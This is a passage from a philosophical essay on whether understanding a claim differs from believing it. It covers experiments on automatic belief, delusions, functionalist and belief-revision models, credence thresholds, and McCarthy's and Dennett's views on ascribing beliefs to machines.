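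These checks are reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it seem. Each student in the first experiment saw only two interrupted falsehoods. In the second, each student saw only one fake smile that came with both a warning and a tone, so the finding that warnings do not help depends on 18 judgments. The first experiment also does not show that interrupted falsehoods regularly turn into beliefs. The tone raised the share of falsehoods that students called true from 21 to 33 per cent, which was just short of statistical significance by the usual standard (p = 0.067). This increase accounts for 12 of the 20 percentage points by which correct answers fell. In the other cases students did not call the definition true, and a Cartesian would expect some of them to say that they had no information.

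In a third experiment, 30 students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark. They then judged some statements about glarks and merely speed-read others. Students were more likely to call a false statement true if they had speed-read it about ten seconds before judging it. This fits the Spinozan model, but a sentence also looks more familiar the second time, and people may take familiarity as a sign of truth.

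### Using false information to pass sentence

Pressing a button marked "true" is weak evidence of belief, because a belief should also affect what a person concludes and does. Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, therefore asked people to make decisions. Participants read crime reports that moved across a screen, with true statements in black and false ones in red. Some read false statements that made the crime seem worse, and others read false statements that made it seem more excusable. Half the participants also watched a line of digits and pressed a button whenever a 5 appeared. Everyone then recommended a prison sentence of 0 to 20 years.

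Readers who could ignore the digits recommended about seven years in prison when the false statements made the crime worse and about six when they excused it, a difference that was not significant. Distracted readers recommended about eleven years and just under six, respectively. The false statements also changed how dangerous and likeable the distracted readers found the criminal. In a further experiment, time pressure had a similar effect on judgments about a student.

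People in this experiment used the false information as they would use a belief, reasoning from it to a decision. But the experiment does not show when they began to believe it. A distracted reader might have understood a red sentence without believing it, failed to remember that it was red, and relied on it later because most statements in a crime report are true. She would then have started treating the sentence as true when she had to choose the criminal's punishment, not when she understood it.

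### Falsehoods that people can use or recognise

Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor tells a person almost nothing about twyrins. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, suspected that this was why people had trouble remembering the falsehoods. By contrast, a listener who learns that George does not own a television can picture him as bookish or unusual, and can remember that picture instead of a sentence tagged "false".

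They showed 20 students photographs of people with statements underneath, each marked true or false of the person. Some statements were uninformative if false ("this person drinks tea for breakfast") and others were informative even if false ("this person owns a television"). A tone again interrupted some trials. Each student saw six interrupted falsehoods of each kind, so this experiment tested the effect more thoroughly than the original. With uninformative falsehoods, the researchers found the same asymmetry as Gilbert. With informative ones, the asymmetry disappeared, and the tone did not make students worse at remembering that a statement was false.

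Their second experiment tested whether people treat a statement as true when nobody has told them whether it is true or false. Sixteen students read statements such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best", and then decided as fast as possible whether a string of letters was an English word. People recognise a word faster when something has just brought its meaning to mind. Students recognised words such as "optimist" in 626 milliseconds on average when the statement was marked true, 721 when it was marked false, and 698 when they did not yet know which it was. If the Spinozan model were right, students should have responded about as quickly after undecided statements as after true ones. They were significantly slower, and their average time was much closer to that for false statements.

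Invented words also prevent people from using what they know. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, used statements on topics their participants already had beliefs about, and found that people could reject false ones efficiently even while doing a second task. They then asked people only to judge whether words were spelled correctly. People had more trouble answering "yes" about the spelling when the statement was false, and "no" when it was true. They had apparently checked the statements against their knowledge, although the task gave them no reason to.

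Richter and colleagues therefore reject both models. They argue that readers need their knowledge of the world to picture the situation a text describes, so they check a statement while still working out what it says. They cite an experiment by Murray Singer in which people read that Dorothy poured a bucket of water on a bonfire and that the fire grew hotter. These readers were then quicker to answer the question "Does water extinguish fire?", presumably because they had already used that fact to test the story. On this account, if the driver can see traffic crossing the bridge, she may begin to doubt that it is closed even before the announcer finishes the sentence.

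Knowledge seems to matter even with Gilbert's own method. Vorms and colleagues (2022) repeated the invented-language experiment and added statements that varied in plausibility. They found that interruption did not make people take implausible statements as true. If anything, people seemed to treat them as false from the start. This is hard to reconcile with the Spinozan model, in which people believe a statement before they assess its plausibility.

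Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2013) tested people's memory for trivia from sources that gave only true statements, only false ones, or half of each. Participants who knew in advance which source was which remembered the sources of true and false statements equally well, and better than participants who didn't know. Knowing did not improve their memory for the source that was right half the time. If memory tagged only falsehoods, knowing that a source was reliable should not have helped people remember which statements came from it. The result suggests that people can tag statements as true as well as false.

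### People who are unsure and have to guess

Street and Richardson (2015) objected in *Descartes Versus Spinoza* that many experiments let people answer only "true" or "false". Someone who is undecided still has to pick one, and if she usually guesses "true", the experimenter will record her guesses as beliefs.

Street and Kingstone (2016) proposed an "informed Cartesian account", in which people start out undecided and, when they have to answer, make a sensible guess from the context. Since most of what people hear is true, "true" is usually a good guess. The account predicts that the bias towards truth will disappear if people can say they are uncertain, and in Street and Kingstone's experiments it did.

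This objection applies fully to the fake smiles, where students had only two options, and less to the invented words, where they could also answer "no information". But "no information" meant that the computer had given no verdict on the definition. A student who remembered that there had been a verdict, but not what it was, had no option that fit and might well have guessed.

### Mandelbaum's defence of automatic belief

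Mandelbaum claims that people cannot consider a proposition without believing it. This is a stronger claim than Gilbert's experiments require, since it covers propositions that people only imagine as well as ones they hear or read. On his view, even someone who considers whether dogs are made of paper believes that they are, at least weakly, and then quickly forms a stronger belief that they are not. In his dissertation, *The Architecture of Belief* (2010), he calls the forming of the first belief a reflex that involves no computation. He adds that his proposal, like all theories about how the mind is organised, will probably turn out to be false, but he thinks it is closer to the truth than its rivals.

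Some of Mandelbaum's best evidence comes from experiments on people who knew their feedback was worthless. In a study by Lee Ross and colleagues, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fakes and heard that they had done well or badly. The experimenters then revealed that they had invented the scores, but participants who had heard good scores still rated themselves above average. Daniel Wegner and colleagues told people before they started that the feedback would be false, and the effect persisted. Mandelbaum argues that a rule of thumb, such as "believe what people tell you", would not explain this, because people can usually stop following a rule when they learn that it does not apply. That is a fair point against the rule of thumb, but the participants had to estimate their ability somehow and had little to go on except the scores. The experiments show that people correct poorly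 for bad information, which they could do whether or not they believed it when they first heard it.

One of Mandelbaum's two replies to Hasson and colleagues is a dilemma. A person cannot tell whether a statement would be informative if false without first considering it, and while she considers it, she either believes it or does not. If she does not, she can withhold belief from any statement, and it would be odd for a mind with this ability to then mark uninformative falsehoods as true. A Cartesian can accept the first part of this argument but deny that the mind marks those falsehoods as true. The mind may just fail to record that they are false, and guess afterwards.

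Mandelbaum's other reply is that people think longer about someone who has no television than about someone who does not drink tea for breakfast, and so remember the first falsehood better. That may well be so, but it explains the result only if the extra thinking continues despite the tone, and he explains the other results by saying that the tone keeps people from thinking further. The reply also doesn't explain why people were slow to recognise "optimist" after a statement nobody had yet called true or false. He could explain that with his claim that belief comes in degrees. Understanding a statement might produce a weak belief, and the label "true" might strengthen it. This is consistent with the recognition times, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any sign of hesitation can count as weak belief.

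Mandelbaum's reply to one objection also raises a problem for his own evidence. The objection is that people know they do not believe in paper dogs. He replies that beliefs are unconscious, and that people report only what seems reasonable to them. He describes a thin man, Fred, who trusts his friends when they say that he has no beer gut but still checks his profile in the mirror and buys baggy shirts. Mandelbaum concludes that Fred believes he has a beer gut. But if reports are a poor guide to belief, the answers students gave about invented words are also a poor guide to what they believed. The prison sentences are better evidence for his view, although one could object that people came to rely on the false statements later.

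The dispute continues, and Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, still present the Cartesian and Spinozan theories as the two broad accounts of how people acquire beliefs. This omits a third account, that people check a statement as they understand it, which has better support when they know something about the subject. The experiments show that people's rejection of a falsehood can be fragile, especially when they know nothing about the topic and learn nothing from the statement's being false, but they don't show that people believe everything they understand.

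### When people cannot reject a belief

Brain damage offers another way to separate believing from rejecting. Mandelbaum argues that if believing is automatic and rejecting is not, damage could leave a patient unable to reject what she hears, but any patient who still understands language should be able to believe it. He thinks evidence from patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex supports this prediction.

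Erik Asp and colleagues (2012) showed misleading advertisements to people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex. These patients believed the claims more than healthy people did, and more than patients with damage outside the prefrontal cortex. They were also more willing to buy the products, even when a disclaimer corrected the advertisement. Asp and colleagues proposed that this part of the brain attaches a "false" tag to ideas, and that without it people lack doubt.

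So a person can apparently understand a claim and its correction and still fail to doubt the claim. A Cartesian can also explain this, because if the damage impairs assessment, patients may fall back on the assumption that people usually tell the truth. The study shows that doubt depends on something besides understanding, but it doesn't show that understanding a claim automatically produces belief in it.

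The Capgras delusion, a rarer condition, separates the two more sharply. People with it insist that someone close to them, often a husband or wife, has been replaced by an impostor who looks the same. Max Coltheart and others explain this with two factors. The first is a loss of the bodily response that familiar faces normally produce. The patient sees a face exactly like his wife's but does not respond to it as he used to, which prompts the thought that she is someone else. The second is a failure to evaluate that thought. The patient keeps believing it although his family and doctors tell him it is false, and some patients even admit the story sounds incredible.

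Researchers posit a second factor mainly because some people have the first without the delusion. Daniel Tranel and colleagues (1995) found patients who recognised familiar faces but showed no special bodily response to them, and who did not think anyone was an impostor. Their damage was in the ventromedial frontal region, which Asp and colleagues connected with credulity. If both findings are right, the credulity that makes someone trust an advertisement is not enough to make him think his wife is an impostor. Coltheart has suggested that the second factor involves a different area, on the right side of the prefrontal cortex. Other researchers doubt there is a separate second factor and think a single disturbance in how the brain weighs surprising evidence could explain the delusion.

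*Spinozan Doxasticism About Delusions* (Bongiorno, 2021) connects the Spinozan model to delusions. On the Spinozan model, a patient with Capgras believes the thought that someone close to him is an impostor as soon as it occurs to him, and then cannot reject it. On the Cartesian model, he comes to believe the thought because he assesses it badly. On either model, he has information that ought to change his mind but doesn't. A model of such a patient would need to include whatever determines what he does with that information. The term "belief evaluation" names a process that no longer works properly in the patient, but it does not yet explain how that process works in a healthy brain.

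### Consequences for the omission argument

If the Spinozan model is right, there is no separate step between understanding and belief for a computational model to leave out. But critics could identify assent with endorsement, which Mandelbaum distinguishes from belief and describes as a conscious choice. For example, Fred believes that he has a beer gut but does not endorse that proposition. If assent is endorsement, Mandelbaum has kept the separate act that Descartes described and has only stopped calling its result belief.

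If the Cartesian model is right instead, assent is a separate step, but the model already describes that step as processing that takes time and attention and that an unrelated task can disrupt. A programmer could write a planner that stores a report, checks it against other reports and then marks it as confirmed or rejected. If another task interrupted the check, the planner would make the errors the Cartesian model predicts. So even if people can understand a claim before they believe it, that does not by itself prevent a computational model from accounting for belief.

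It also does not follow that assent consists only of such processing. The library model specifies when the librarian decides that a book is fiction, but does not explain her ability to decide. Like the planner's tag "true", her tags do nothing unless somebody treats tagged books differently. Even in the Spinozan library, where factual books have no tag, a book counts as factual because of how the librarian uses it.

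The experiments measure responses such as which button a student presses or how many years in prison a reader recommends. Someone who thinks belief consists in effects like these will say that Gilbert and his critics were studying assent itself, while someone who thinks assent is an inner act that produces the effects will say they were studying when that act happens and what disturbs it. Both would expect the same answers from the students, so a better experiment of this kind would not settle which of them is right.

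## Belief as a role in an information-processing system

Functionalists hold that belief consists in causes and effects like the ones these experiments measured. This is the main reply to the third premise of the omission argument, that no representation or rule amounts to taking something as true. Functionalists agree that no representation amounts to this by itself. In their view, a person takes a representation as true when her mind uses it in a certain way, so a model that fully described this use would also describe her assent.

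### The causes and effects of a belief

A hard drive can be plastic or steel and can work with magnetic tape or lasers. It is a hard drive because a computer can put it into states that later produce the right outputs. Functionalists think that beliefs are like this too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four causal relations that philosophers have often taken to be characteristic of belief. For the driver, they come to roughly this:

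1. If she believes that a red flag means the bridge is closed, and that the red flag is up, thinking about both will typically cause her to believe that the bridge is closed.
2. Looking at a barrier in good light will typically cause her to believe that there is a barrier.
3. If she believes that turning off will get her to the hospital sooner, and she wants to get there soon, she will typically form the intention to turn off.
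4. If she believes that the bridge is closed and has no reason to hide it, she will typically say so.

How people act on one belief depends on their other beliefs and their desires. Someone who expects rain takes an umbrella only if she thinks it will keep her dry and minds getting wet. A Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason never to show it. For this reason, some earlier philosophers failed to define each belief by outward behaviour alone, and functionalists include a belief's relations to other mental states in its role. This makes the role of even a simple belief very large.

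### Fodor's inner sentences

Functionalism leaves open what inside a person plays the role of a belief. Jerry Fodor answered that it is a sentence in an inner language, which he called the language of thought and took to be the same for all humans. Stephen Schiffer's image of a "belief box" fits Fodor's theory. When the driver believes that the bridge is closed, an inner sentence with that meaning is in her belief box. If she wanted the bridge to be closed, the same sentence would be in her "desire box".

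Fodor's case for inner sentences starts from the fact that anyone who can think that the lorry blocked the bus can normally also think that the bus blocked the lorry. People can also think indefinitely many thoughts they have never had. Neither fact is surprising if thoughts, like sentences, have parts that the mind can rearrange.

Maps have such parts too, and some philosophers think that beliefs are more like maps. If someone moves a mountain on a map, its distance from every town changes at once, whereas a system that stored the distances as sentences would have to work out each new one. But people's beliefs are often vague or contradictory, and a map cannot easily contradict itself or show that there are some lakes east of the mountain without showing how many.

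The theory also has to explain beliefs that a person holds without having stored them. Someone who knows that there are eight planets believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. The usual answer is that she believes these things implicitly, because she could quickly derive them from a sentence she has stored. "Quickly" has no exact limit, so this answer leaves no sharp line between what she already believes and what she would only work out if someone asked.

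Daniel Dennett described a harder case, a chess program that nearly always brings its queen out early. No line of the program contains that instruction, and nobody could quickly derive it from the code. The tendency results from many separate strategies working together. If a person could have a belief in this way, she would have it because of a pattern in what she does, without a stored sentence that expresses it.

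### One sentence in two stores

Suppose the route planner has one store for hypotheses and another for premises it can act on. The trip to the hospital takes 12 minutes over the bridge and 25 minutes by a crossing upstream. The planner also has a rule that if the bridge is closed, the number 9 bus will be late.

1. A motorist reports that the bridge is closed, and the program writes "the bridge is closed" in the hypothesis store.
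2. The program applies the bus rule and writes "the number 9 will be late" in the same store, with a note that this depends on the first sentence.
3. The route finder reads only the premise store, so it still sends cars over the bridge.
4. The program has an unchecked hypothesis, so it requests a picture from a camera at the bridge. The picture shows a barrier.
5. The program moves "the bridge is closed" to the premise store. The conclusion about the bus moves with it and no longer counts as hypothetical.
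6. The route finder drops the bridge and gives the 25-minute route. The program answers "yes" to anyone who asks whether the bridge is closed, and it stops requesting pictures.
7. A phone's location record then seems to show a car crossing the bridge. Earlier, the record would just have counted against a hypothesis. Now it conflicts with a premise, so the program has to discount the record or take the sentence out of the premise store.

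The sentence itself never changes. Like Frege's judgment stroke, step 5 marks a change in the status of a content without adding to the content, so the regress does not begin. The names of the stores don't matter, because if the engineers swapped only the labels, the planner would act on the sentences in the store marked "hypotheses".

But step 5 could equally be acceptance, which does not require belief. If a dispatcher typed "the bridge is closed" into the premise store for an emergency drill, the route finder would treat the sentence the same way. Acceptance is usually more under a person's control than belief, and more closely tied to a particular task. To model belief, the engineers would have to let evidence decide what goes into the store, and make its contents available for every task. Whether a sentence is a belief therefore depends on how it got into the store and what would remove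 it, as well as on its use in planning.

### Whether the belief box explains anything

Critics can object that the belief box only names what needs explaining. In a play by Molière, a medical student says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to put people to sleep. Similarly, saying that a sentence is a belief because it is in the belief box does not help if the box is just whatever makes a sentence a belief.

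The criticism of the phrase is fair, but the theory can describe the box's workings without mentioning belief. The seven steps above mention only stores, rules, a camera and a route finder. The human case is harder because the descriptions of the four causal relations contain the words "believe", "want" and "intention", so they seem to explain belief in terms of belief.

David Lewis, building on an idea of Frank Ramsey's, proposed to define all the mental states together and replace their names with letters. A tiny definition for the planner would be: "There are states *X* and *Y* such that a picture of a barrier typically causes *X*, a request for a route to the hospital typically causes *Y*, and *X* and *Y* together typically cause a route that avoids the bridge." *X* has a small part of the role of a belief and *Y* a small part of the role of a desire, but the definition contains neither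 word. A definition for human beings would be an enormous sentence of the same form. Functionalism can avoid the circle this way, but it does not yet give the full explanation, because nobody has written that sentence.

It is also unclear how much of the role a state must play to count as a belief. A man with the Capgras delusion may say that an impostor has replaced his wife, yet go on living with the supposed impostor and hardly look for his real wife. Some philosophers conclude that he does not believe what he says, and others that his state is somewhere between believing it and not believing it. Functionalists can accept such in-between states, but then they must also accept that "Does he assent?" sometimes has no yes-or-no answer, which Newman would have denied.

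Another objection is that a list of causes and effects leaves out the standard that beliefs have to meet. A false belief is a mistake, but an unfulfilled desire is not. And if the driver believes that the bridge is closed, and that if it is closed the ferry will be crowded, she *ought* to believe that the ferry will be crowded. The first of the four causal relations implies only that she typically will. Functionalists might reply that some states have functions that they can fail to perform, as a heart can fail to pump. But on Ruth Millikan's account, a state's function depends on the history of the system, so a functionalist who gives this reply has to include that history in the theory.

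### Belief revision and the decision to accept

When the location record conflicted with the premise, the planner had to select what to drop. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a formal theory of such changes in belief, now called AGM after their initials. It represents what a person believes as a set of sentences, *K*, that includes everything its members logically imply. The person believes *p* if *p* is in *K*, disbelieves it if *not-p* is in *K*, and suspends judgment if neither is in *K*.

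The theory has three operations:

- Expansion, *K* + *p*, adds *p* and whatever then follows.
- Contraction, *K* ÷ *p*, removes *p*, and enough else that the remaining sentences no longer imply it.
- Revision, *K* ∗ *p*, adds *p* and keeps the set consistent, if *p* is itself consistent.

Revision can be broken down into a contraction followed by an expansion: *K* ∗ *p* = (*K* ÷ *not-p*) + *p*. The system first gives up enough beliefs that the rest no longer imply *not-p*, then adds *p*.

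Suppose the driver believes that the council's website lists every closed bridge, and that this bridge is not on the list. It follows that the bridge is open. When she learns that it is closed, she has to give up one of these beliefs, and logic alone does not determine which. The theory therefore ranks her beliefs by how reluctant she is to give them up. If she has just read the list carefully but has little faith in the council, she will stop believing that the website lists every closed bridge.

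AGM also sets conditions that any rational revision should meet. One of them, the success postulate, requires that *p* is always in *K* ∗ *p*, so the agent ends up believing the new sentence, whatever it is. If the input is a stranger's remark that the bridge has flown away, she will believe it and give up any belief that conflicts with it.

The postulate is reasonable if *p* is always something the agent has already decided to accept. But on that reading the omission argument is right about AGM, which describes in detail what an agent should do once she has accepted a sentence and leaves out how she comes to accept it.

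In the 1990s Makinson, Sven Ove Hansson and others developed non-prioritised revision, in which new information does not automatically win. In Makinson's version, called screened revision, the agent protects a core of beliefs and rejects any input that conflicts with it. Hansson and colleagues later studied a more general version with a set *C* of sentences the agent finds credible:

- *K* ∘ *p* = *K* ∗ *p*, if *p* is in *C*;
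- *K* ∘ *p* = *K*, if *p* is not in *C*.

The agent now first decides whether to accept *p*, and revises her beliefs only if she does. If "the bridge has flown away" is not in *C*, she keeps her beliefs as they were before the stranger's remark.

Hansson also described semi-revision, which works the other way round. The agent first adds the new sentence to a stock of stored sentences, then removes enough sentences to restore consistency, possibly including the new one. The first design resembles the Cartesian model that Gilbert tested, and semi-revision resembles the Spinozan one. This shows that both models can be written as procedures, but it is not evidence about human psychology.

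The logician supplies *C* as a list, so the formula specifies which sentences the agent accepts but not what makes them credible. A program, however, could work out what belongs in *C*, for example by counting a report as credible if a camera confirms it or two independent sources agree. A critic could then no longer object that the model has no step for assent, and would have to argue instead that a step carried out by rule is not assent.

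### From a credence to a belief

AGM sorts sentences into those a person believes, those she disbelieves and those on which she suspends judgment. Other models give her a credence in each proposition and adjust it as evidence comes in. Suppose the driver's credence that the bridge is closed is 0.05. On her way she passes an electronic sign that shows a warning with probability 0.95 if the bridge is closed, and with probability 0.01 if it is open. The sign is showing the warning. By Bayes' theorem, her new credence should be:

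P(closed | warning) = (0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) = 0.0475 / 0.057 ≈ 0.83

Counting days may be easier. Out of 10,000 days, the bridge is closed on 500, and the warning appears on 475 of those. The bridge is open on the other 9,500, and the warning appears on 95 of those. So the warning appears on 570 days, and the bridge is closed on 475 of them, or about 83 per cent. If she passed a second, independent and equally reliable sign that also showed a warning, her credence that the bridge is closed would rise to about 0.998.

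It is not obvious whether someone with a credence of 0.83 believes that the bridge is closed, and taking the detour does not show that a driver or a planner believes it. Suppose the trip over the bridge takes 12 minutes if it is open and 40 if the driver has to turn back. If her credence in a closure is *c*, the bridge route takes 12 + 28*c* minutes on average, so the 25-minute detour is faster on average whenever *c* is above about 0.46. A planner that minimised the average time would take the detour at a credence of 0.5, but a driver who thinks the chances are even plainly does not believe that the bridge is closed. If turning back made the trip 400 minutes long, the planner would take the detour even at the original credence of 0.05.

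The calculation also treats "the sign is showing a warning" as certain, much as AGM treats its inputs. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for uncertain evidence. If she is only 70 per cent sure that she saw a warning, she should take a weighted average of 0.83 and the credence she would have if there were no warning, about 0.003. The result is roughly 0.58. The rule allows the evidence to be uncertain, but the 70 per cent still has to come from outside the calculation.

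### The lottery paradox

Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, is an objection to the view that a person believes whatever her credence in reaches a threshold, such as 0.99. With that threshold, the driver would not believe that the bridge is closed after one sign, but she would after two. Now suppose she knows that a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and that exactly one will win.

1. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999. This is above the threshold, so she believes that it will lose.
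2. The same is true of every other ticket, so she believes of each one that it will lose.
3. If she believes several things, she should also believe that they are all true. So she should believe that every ticket will lose.
4. But she is certain that one ticket will win.

Her beliefs contradict each other, although there is nothing wrong with her credences. Eleven tickets are enough to cause trouble. The probability that the first ten will all lose is exactly 0.99, but for the first eleven it is 0.989. So she believes of each of the eleven that it will lose, but not that all eleven will. Raising the threshold to another value below 1 doesn't help, because the same problem arises in a bigger lottery. If the threshold is 1, she believes only what she is certain of, which is very little.

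Kyburg rejected the third step, but AGM cannot, because its belief sets include everything their members imply. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every sentence, so an AGM system that added every sentence above a threshold would believe everything.

Other philosophers reject the first step because they think belief settles a question, while even a very high credence can leave it open. People with lottery tickets check the result, though they would have no reason to if they believed their tickets would lose. By contrast, a mother who believes that her son is at school does not ring to find out.

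On this view, Newman's mathematician had a high credence in his theorem but had not yet closed the question. The planner closes the question when it moves the sentence to the premise store and stops requesting pictures. A person can stop looking into something just because she is tired, so to settle a question she must also rely on the answer from then on. A planner can do that too, so the gap between credence and belief does not show that belief is something other than processing.

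Finding the right rule for when to treat a question as settled is harder. Hannes Leitgeb proposes, roughly, that a belief's probability should stay above one half whatever the person learns that is compatible with her beliefs. The belief that ticket 1 will lose fails this test, because its probability would fall to one half if she learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2.

If the driver considers only whether the bridge is closed or open, her credence of 0.83 passes. But suppose she distinguishes ten equally likely reasons for a closure, one of which is a burst water main. If she learned that the bridge was either open or closed because of a burst main, the probability that it was closed would fall to one third. Whether she may believe that the bridge is closed therefore depends on how finely she divides up the possibilities. That seems a serious drawback, although people may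 also stop believing things when they start to think about all the details.

### Dennett's intentional stance

An engineer can point to the store that holds the planner's premises. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argues that a believer does not need such a store. He describes three ways to predict what a system will do. The first, the physical stance, uses the laws of physics. The second, the design stance, assumes that the system will work as designed. It lets anyone predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if someone had pumped the clock full of liquid helium, they would have to go back to the physical stance.

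Someone who takes the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in great detail is a believer in the fullest sense. He regards belief as objective because whether the strategy works is a matter of fact, but the pattern that makes it work is visible only to someone who adopts the stance.

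His main rule is to credit a system with believing all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, which usually consists mostly of true beliefs. The driver might wrongly believe that the bridge is closed because she correctly believes that the radio announcer said so and was not joking.

Dennett also explains why beliefs can seem to be sentences in the head. In his view, language makes people be more exact than they otherwise would, like a diner who orders baked beans and is asked how many he would like. People likewise give precise wording to convictions that had no precise form before.

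Dennett had earlier been more cautious. He wrote, in a passage quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), that some computers are undeniably intentional systems whether or not they can have thoughts or desires. In *True Believers* he no longer separates being an intentional system from having such states. If he is right, belief does not require the inner act of assent that some critics look for.

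Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, also defines belief by a pattern, but he includes conscious experience in it. He compares beliefs to personality traits such as extraversion, which is a matter of having certain tendencies, whatever one's brain is like. Suppose Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan acts, thinks and feels just as she does about them but has a different inner architecture. Schwitzgebel argues that if we said Jordan only "schmelieves" it, we would soon want a word for what the two have in common. He thinks this word would be the more useful one, and that what it describes is what we mean, or should mean, by "believe".

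Mandelbaum and Jake Quilty-Dunn object that a scientific account of belief has to examine the underlying architecture. Schwitzgebel replies that this would give us a science of belief in humans, or in mammals, rather than an account of belief in general. Both kinds of research seem worth doing. But when asking whether a system unlike us could believe something, it would be a mistake to assume from the start that only our architecture can support belief.

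### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had an engineer's reasons for ascribing beliefs to machines. In his note *Are Beliefs an Epi-Phenomenon?* (1972), he pointed out that a person's bank balance is more stable than any of the ways she finds out about it, such as reading a statement, telephoning the bank or adding up her cheques. He had never been jailed for writing a cheque, but he was sure something bad would happen if he wrote one for a twin-engined aeroplane. He was more certain that people have this belief than of anything scientists could tell him about how the brain stores it.

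McCarthy (1979) held in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. This can be useful even to someone who has the whole program. She usually cannot observe the program's current state, and simulating the program might be a billion times too slow. It may also be easier to find a fault by asking what the program wrongly believes. If a shared computer does not run someone's job, perhaps it wrongly believes that he has used up his quota.

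In his simplest example, he ascribed to a thermostat three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. The thermostat has no opinion about the weather or about who won the battle of Waterloo, and it does not believe that it has beliefs. It also does not have to understand the concept "too cold", because the words are part of our language, not the thermostat's.

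McCarthy wrote *B*(*s*, *p*) for the claim that a machine in state *s* believes *p*, and listed conditions for a good choice of *B*. The beliefs should include some of their obvious consequences, change sensibly with observation and be as consistent as possible. They should make the machine's behaviour look rational, given its goals. If the machine makes statements, it should believe them unless it is lying. There should be no more beliefs than the behaviour requires, which rules out ascribing any to a stone. The thermostat meets several of these conditions, although it does no reasoning.

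When the upstairs of his house became too hot, McCarthy asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken, and the actual cause was a stuck valve.

### Whether beliefs come too cheap

John Searle replied in 1980 that a theory on which thermostats have beliefs must be wrong. Real beliefs, he said, can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or rational, and nothing about a piece of metal on a wall could make its beliefs any of these. McCarthy answered in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he did not think all machinery has beliefs, and that telephones and light switches have none. But he thought it proper to tell a child that holding a candle under a thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. He compared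 this to mathematicians counting 0 and 1 as numbers, although nobody would need numbers if there were never more than one thing to count. Complexity is not the test either, since cars are more complex than thermostats but harder to credit with beliefs, as he observed in a note to a draft of *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979).

These replies show that talk of a thermostat's beliefs can be disciplined and useful, but not that the thermostat has any. McCarthy himself said that all his reasons for ascribing beliefs come from the limits of what we can find out and predict. A heating engineer who understands the thermostat completely has no need to mention its beliefs, and whether it has any should not depend on how much she knows. Dennett's strategy has a similar problem, because it can work for lightning, which has no beliefs. He reports that an electrician protected his water pump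 by reasoning that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking another.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter test, the "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many stimuli, and no single chemical or physiological explanation covers just those cases. In each case, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. Beliefs and desires therefore explain something that the mechanisms do not. A simple thermostat seems to fail this test, because a single mechanism explains everything it does. McCarthy noted that different kinds of thermostat have different mechanisms but the same three "beliefs". That is a reason to describe them all in the same way, but the behaviour of any single thermostat still lacks the variety of an animal's.

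Dennett accepts that the thermostat is at the bottom of a scale. The same device would work just as well connected to a different kind of machine, so its states are hardly about rooms. If engineers gave it more sensors and more ways to act, it would work in fewer surroundings, and its states would come to be about this room in particular. Dennett doesn't think it would suddenly begin to have real beliefs at any point along the way.

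The planner with two stores is further up the scale and, unlike the thermostat, can represent something without acting on it. It can hold "the bridge is closed" as a hypothesis and go on sending cars over the bridge, whereas the thermostat's "too cold" state simply turns on the heat. If assent is one way of using a representation among others, a system needs at least two ways of using representations before it makes sense to say that it has assented. A functionalist can therefore deny that thermostats assent to anything without supposing that the driver has some extra ingredient.

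That still doesn't show that the planner has beliefs. It makes few inferences, and it would not be surprised if a lorry came off the bridge. Fred Dretske thought that beliefs require a rich set of representations acquired partly by learning, but he regarded exactly how rich as a matter of terminology. Critics such as Searle think that no amount of richness would be enough.

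## Whether belief also needs feeling, choice or the thinker's own act

Critics who think that no computational model, however rich, could account for belief have to say what it would lack. Some say it would lack the feeling that a proposition is true. Others point to the will, since people can choose whether to say what they believe. Still others hold that people draw their conclusions themselves, whereas a machine's conclusions come entirely from its rules.

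### Cohen on belief and acceptance

L. Jonathan Cohen defined belief in terms of feeling in a 1989 paper and then in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). Alston's *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith* quotes his definitions. To believe that *p* is to be disposed, when one attends to the matter, "normally to feel it true that *p* and false that not-*p*". To accept that *p* is to have or adopt a policy of using *p* as a premise in deciding what to do or think, whether or not one feels it to be true. On this account, people choose what they accept but simply find themselves with beliefs.

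Cohen asked whether a jury's verdict should declare what its members believe or what they accept. Suppose a witness blurts out that the defendant once confessed, and the judge tells the jury to disregard the remark. Whenever one of the jurors thinks about the case, she can't help feeling that he is guilty. She can still reason only from the other evidence and vote to acquit, in which case she accepts that he is innocent without believing it.

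Mosterín (2002), in *Acceptance Without Belief*, describes someone planning a toll bridge. As engineer, he assumes more heavy lorries than he has reason to expect, so that the bridge will be strong enough. As financial manager, he assumes very little traffic, so that the company will not be ruined if few people come. He believes neither figure, and could hardly believe both, but he can accept each for its own purpose. Mosterín thinks that Descartes, who made judgment an act of will, was describing acceptance, and that Hume was describing belief.

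This distinction threatens the functional account, because the planner treats the sentences in its premise store much as a person treats what she accepts. A critic can argue as follows:

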